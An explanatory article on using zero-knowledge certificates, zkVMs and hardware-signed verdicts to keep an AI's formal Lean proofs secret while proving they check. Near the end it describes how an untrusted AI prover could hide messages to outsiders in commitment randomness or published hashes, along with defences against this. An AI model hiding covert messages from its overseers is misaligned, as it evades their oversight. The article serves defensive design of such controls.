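An operator who keeps an AI system's proofs secret can still convince outsiders that the proofs exist. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, a prover convinces a verifier that some secret passes a test, and the verifier learns nothing else about the secret. Here the secret is a formal proof and the test is the checking program. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. According to *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026), the verifier must reject false statements "except with negligible probability". A correct kernel always rejects them, so keeping the proof secret leaves outsiders with a negligible chance of accepting a false statement.

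Cryptographers call their evidence a proof too, but "certificate" is a clearer name when the secret is itself a proof.

### A protocol with locked boxes

Take a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. A three-colouring makes each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For a large graph, a colouring can be very hard to find but is easy to check. A prover who knows one can convince a verifier by repeating this round many times:

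1. The prover shuffles the colours at random, for example by turning every red point blue, every blue point green and every green point red.
2. The prover writes each point's new colour on a slip of paper and locks each slip in its own box.
3. The verifier picks one line at random.
4. The prover unlocks the boxes at the two ends of that line, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

An honest prover always passes. In each round, the verifier sees two different colours in random order, which they could have written down without the prover. They can't combine several rounds to work out the colouring, because the prover shuffles the colours each time.

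Now suppose the graph has four points, each joined to the other three. It has six lines and no three-colouring, so however a cheating prover fills the boxes, at least one line has matching ends. The verifier picks that line with a probability of at least 1/6. The cheat therefore survives n rounds with a probability of at most

(5/6)ⁿ,

which is about 16% after 10 rounds, 1 in 9,100 after 50, and 1 in 83 million after 100. For a graph with m lines the bound is (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, so a graph with a million lines needs about 18 million rounds to reach 1 in 83 million.

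Computers use *commitments* instead of boxes. The prover attaches a long random number to the colour and publishes a hash of the two, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal them. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the colour and the number, and the verifier checks that they produce the same hash.

### From colourings to theorems

Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that a protocol for three-colouring can be used for any statement whose evidence is short and quick to check. A program can translate such a statement into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the evidence exists, and can turn the evidence into a colouring. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP, and Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues state in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* that zero-knowledge protocols exist for all of it. The result assumes that secure commitments exist.

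The statement "this theorem has a formal proof of at most N symbols" is in NP, because a checker can efficiently verify the proof. For Lean, the statement also needs a limit on the checker's running time, since a short Lean proof can start a very long evaluation. Without any limits, the statement would only be that the theorem is provable, which no program can decide in general. The verifier learns N, but the prover can hide the proof's exact length by choosing a larger N than necessary.

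Coloured graphs are impractical for a real Lean proof. The graph would need at least as many lines as the checker takes steps, so the protocol would take billions of rounds. The protocol also convinces only the verifier, who picks the lines. A recording of the session wouldn't convince anyone else, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the lines beforehand.

### A short certificate for a long check

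Micali's computationally sound proofs deal with both problems. The prover produces a short certificate that a long check succeeded, and anyone can examine it later. In outline, the prover does the following:

1. Rewrite the formal proof in a redundant form in which any mistake affects much of the text. A reader who looks at a few random places will then probably notice that something is wrong.
2. Hash the pieces of the rewritten proof in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the *root*, is left.
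3. Hash the root, and use the result to decide which places to reveal.
4. Publish the root, the contents of those places, and the hashes that connect them to the root.

The prover uses the hash function to compute from the root which places to reveal, instead of having the verifier choose them at random. The prover can't see the choice and then correct only those places, because any change to the text changes the root and therefore the choice. The certificate is short because each revealed place needs only the chain of hashes connecting it up the tree to the root, which is about 30 hashes if the rewritten proof has a billion pieces.

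The revealed places still show fragments of the proof, so later designs hide them too. Such a certificate is usually called a zk-SNARK. The "ARK" stands for "argument of knowledge", and cryptographers say "argument" when the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

A forger can start with a bad proof, compute the root, and see whether the hash happens to select only places that look right. If not, the forger changes the text slightly and tries again. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸, a machine making 10¹⁸ attempts per second would need about ten trillion years. A certificate for 0 = 1 may therefore exist, but finding it is practically impossible, which is the weaker guarantee described in the first section.

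### Assumptions that a capable AI might break

Unlike the kernel's guarantee, a certificate's guarantee depends on how clever the AI is, because it assumes that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding two different texts with the same hash. This assumption is questionable here, since people would seal an AI's proofs because they thought it might be much better at mathematics than they are.

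Some certificates need stronger assumptions than others. A Groth16 certificate, a popular type, is only 256 bytes long, but its security depends on elliptic curves and on a one-time setup that produces secret numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge certificates. In March 2026 Google announced a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that the attack is projected to need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take minutes. Google kept its method secret and published a Groth16 certificate that the method exists. A quantum computer that could run the method could probably also forge Groth16 certificates.

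Certificates that rely only on hash functions avoid this threat, but an AI might find a weakness in the hash function. An operator who is very worried could go back to the interactive protocol and use commitments that no amount of computing can open in two ways. Then even a prover with unlimited computing power can't beat the (5/6)ⁿ bound. Secrecy would instead depend on limits to the verifier's computing power, an assumption that is easier to accept if the verifier is human. However, this approach takes an enormous number of rounds, and the prover must convince each person separately.

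### Turning a proof checker into equations

A modern certificate system can't run a proof checker directly. Somebody has to express the check as equations between numbers. For the toy system from the first section, we could give every formula a number and record the numbers of its left and right parts. Suppose a line with formula c cites a line with formula a and a line with formula b, where b has left part L and right part R. Modus ponens is correct if

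L − a = 0 and R − c = 0.

Each line also needs a switch s, and the equation s(1 − s) = 0 ensures that s is 0 or 1. Multiplying the two equations above by s makes them apply only when s is 1. The equations for axioms get the factor 1 − s, so they apply when s is 0. The prover fills in all the values and keeps them hidden.

The system then combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are the same. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so comparing them at one random point is enough. If d is 30 million and there are about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, the chance of missing a difference is less than 1 in 10⁶⁸.

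That tiny number does not help if the designer leaves out an equation. The faulty toy checker did not check that cited lines come earlier, and a list of equations can omit the same check. The circular "proof" of q would then satisfy every equation, and the prover would get a valid certificate for q.

Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford presented zkPi, the first system of this kind for Lean, in 2024. Luo and colleagues had already produced zero-knowledge certificates that a logical formula has no solution, and *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, did the same for a richer logic that engineers use to verify programs. Lean is harder because its kernel evaluates expressions as it checks their types. Equations can't evaluate anything, so the prover has to work out every step in advance and supply the steps as hidden values. The equations then confirm that each step follows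 one of Lean's typing rules. For example, when a proof applies a function to an input, they confirm that the input has the type the function accepts.

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh reported that zkPi could produce a short certificate for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib, taking at most 4.5 minutes for each. zkPi doesn't support Lean's quotient types, which mathematicians use to treat related objects as equal, or the rule that a function f is the same as `fun x => f x`. SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner* reports that the work won the US National Security Agency's annual prize.

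### Running a whole Lean checker in a virtual machine

Designing equations for each typing rule by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, instead uses equations for a processor's instructions. A programmer compiles an ordinary program for that processor, and the zkVM certifies that the program ran correctly on a hidden input.

*microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a course project at MIT, used this method to run nanoda, the independent Lean checker written in Rust, inside a zkVM called SP1. The project removed nanoda's parser, printing functions and support for parallel processing, but nanoda could still check all of Lean. The table shows the results for three tiny theorems.

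| Theorem | Lean's own check | Making the certificate | Verifying the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not not not A" implies "not A" | 1.2 milliseconds | 15 minutes | 292 milliseconds |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 milliseconds | 19 minutes | 274 milliseconds |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 milliseconds | 16 minutes | 276 milliseconds |

Each certificate is about 4 kilobytes. Verifying one takes at least 100 times as long as checking the proof directly, so for theorems like these the only benefit is secrecy. A final step that compresses and hides the evidence takes up most of the time, but it takes no longer for larger proofs. Without this step, the last theorem took two minutes.

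Two minutes is still about 46,000 times as long as Lean's own check. Nanoda took about 28 minutes to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so at the same ratio a certificate would take nearly two and a half years on one machine. This estimate is very rough. Some of the two minutes is probably fixed overhead, and an operator could divide a large proof among many machines.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a checker for a smaller language, µLean, in a programming language designed for certificates. It certified the same three theorems in 3 to 67 seconds. But ordinary Lean proofs don't fit into µLean, and the software couldn't handle a proof that √2 is irrational.

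Ix, a Lean package first released in October 2025, has the most ambitious goals. In Reservoir's *ix* (2025), its developers say they plan to prove the correctness of all of Mathlib with a certificate of about one kilobyte that anyone could verify in under 100 milliseconds. They say a Groth16 certificate for Fermat's Last Theorem would take 256 bytes. The software is still "pre-alpha", and the developers tell people not to use it for anything. They haven't released IxVM, the part that would check Lean proofs inside a certificate. They have an ordinary checker with a machine-checked theorem that it never accepts a proof of False, but that theorem doesn't cover IxVM.

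### A valid certificate for a false claim

The certificate that Google published in March shows what can go wrong. Google wanted people to be able to verify its result without "providing a roadmap for bad actors", as Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* puts it. The certificate's hidden input was a quantum circuit. A program inside SP1 simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, confirmed that the answers were right, and counted the resources the circuit used, including Toffoli gates, which are demanding to run on a quantum computer. Google's two circuits needed 2.1 million and 2.7 million of these gates.

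Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a certificate for a circuit with no Toffoli gates at all. Google's unpatched software accepted it. The circuit really used nearly six million, but two bugs in Google's program helped to conceal this:

- The circuit file gives each operation's type as a number from 0 to 17, and the program didn't check that the number was in this range. With a carefully chosen larger number, it skipped the code that counts the gate and went straight to the code that performs it.
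- The program let an operation use the same qubit as both input and output. This could reset the qubit to zero, which a real quantum circuit can't do with such a gate, and it made the circuit much easier to design.

The cryptography worked correctly. The certificate established that Google's program had run and produced this output. Google has fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims are unaffected. If Google had published the circuit, anyone could have looked at what it contained. With only a certificate, readers would probably not have suspected a forger who claimed two million gates instead of zero.

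A certified Lean checker has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues warn that a bug in the checker could let someone obtain a valid certificate for a bogus proof. The version of nanoda they cite dates from September 2025, before the repairs of July and August 2026, so someone who knew about those bugs could presumably have exploited them. Each certificate is also tied to one exact version of the program. After a repair, outsiders can't recheck anything themselves and have to ask whoever holds the proofs for new certificates.

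The zkVM must also be correct. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announces that the company's engineers and the security company Nethermind used Lean to verify the equations for SP1's core processor instructions. But the Ethereum Foundation notes that this work assumes, among other things, that the machine's memory behaves consistently and that Lean's kernel is correct. An SP1 certificate for a Lean theorem would therefore still depend on Lean's kernel, even if the checker running inside SP1 were nanoda.

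### What a certificate can still give away

Zero knowledge protects the prover's secret, but it doesn't stop the prover from sending the verifier other messages. In the protocol with locked boxes, the prover attaches a random number to each colour and reveals two of these numbers in every round. If each number has 256 bits, an AI acting as the prover could choose them to encode 100 × 2 × 256 = 51,200 bits of text over 100 rounds, or about 6,400 characters, while the verifier learns nothing about the colouring.

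The operator can prevent this by having trusted software make the certificate instead of the AI. The AI submits its proof to a sealed filter, where the software chooses the random values and produces the certificate. Zero knowledge then ensures that the certificate looks the same whichever valid proof the AI submitted. The AI can still decide whether to submit a proof, as it could with the bare theorem list.

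Wang and colleagues' system doesn't quite achieve this. It publishes a hash of the checker's whole input, including the proof, and the number of definitions and theorems in that input. Wang and colleagues claim that an outsider can't learn anything about the proof, but anyone who guesses the exact file can use the hash to confirm the guess. An AI could also put a few bits of a message into this hash, as it could with an escrow fingerprint. Adding random data before hashing would solve both problems.

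Every certificate also has to identify the theorem, or nobody would know what it certifies. Revealing the theorem is harmless if it is the Riemann hypothesis, but a theorem stating that a company's secret program is safe would normally contain the program. The company could instead publish a hash of the program and certify that the program with this hash meets its specification. Readers would still need to see the specification.

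Readers also learn no mathematics from a certificate. Trail of Bits similarly points out that Google's announcement established an improvement that nobody outside the team could build on.

### Public replay and signed verdicts

The checker evmlean makes the proof public instead of hiding it. It is a Lean kernel written in Solidity, a language for programs that run on Ethereum and similar blockchains. These are public networks in which many computers repeat each computation and compare the results. Anyone could rerun evmlean's check and read the proof, which would stay on the public record permanently. If an untrusted AI wrote the proof, any message it contained would remain there too.

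The program is a demonstration for small proofs. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"*, it exceeds Ethereum's current limit on code size, so for now it needs a test network or another chain with a higher limit. It gave no wrong verdicts on the arena's 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs, but it declined 11 invalid and 44 valid ones, including Mathlib and Lean's standard library.

Trusted hardware can keep a proof secret with much less computation than a zkVM needs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to read. The processor computes a hash of the program, runs it, and signs the hash and the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An operator could run nanoda this way and publish a signed statement that nanoda had accepted a proof of the theorem. The program runs at close to its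 normal speed, so checking even a proof as large as Alpöge's would be practical.

| Method | Can outsiders read the proof? | What they must trust besides the Lean checker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge certificate | No | The cryptography and the equations or zkVM | Minutes for a tiny theorem |
| Replay on a blockchain | Yes | The network, unless they replay the check themselves | Many computers repeat the work |
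| Hardware-signed verdict | No | The chip and its manufacturer | Special hardware |

The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who has it can sign a verdict on any statement, including False. In 2018 researchers extracted signing keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow. The signature is supposed to convince people who don't trust the operator, but the operator is best placed to attack the machine because it is in their own building.

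An operator could publish both a signed verdict and a zero-knowledge certificate for an important theorem. A forger would then have to break both the hardware and the cryptography. The two methods should also run different Lean checkers, so that a bug in one checker isn't enough for a forgery.
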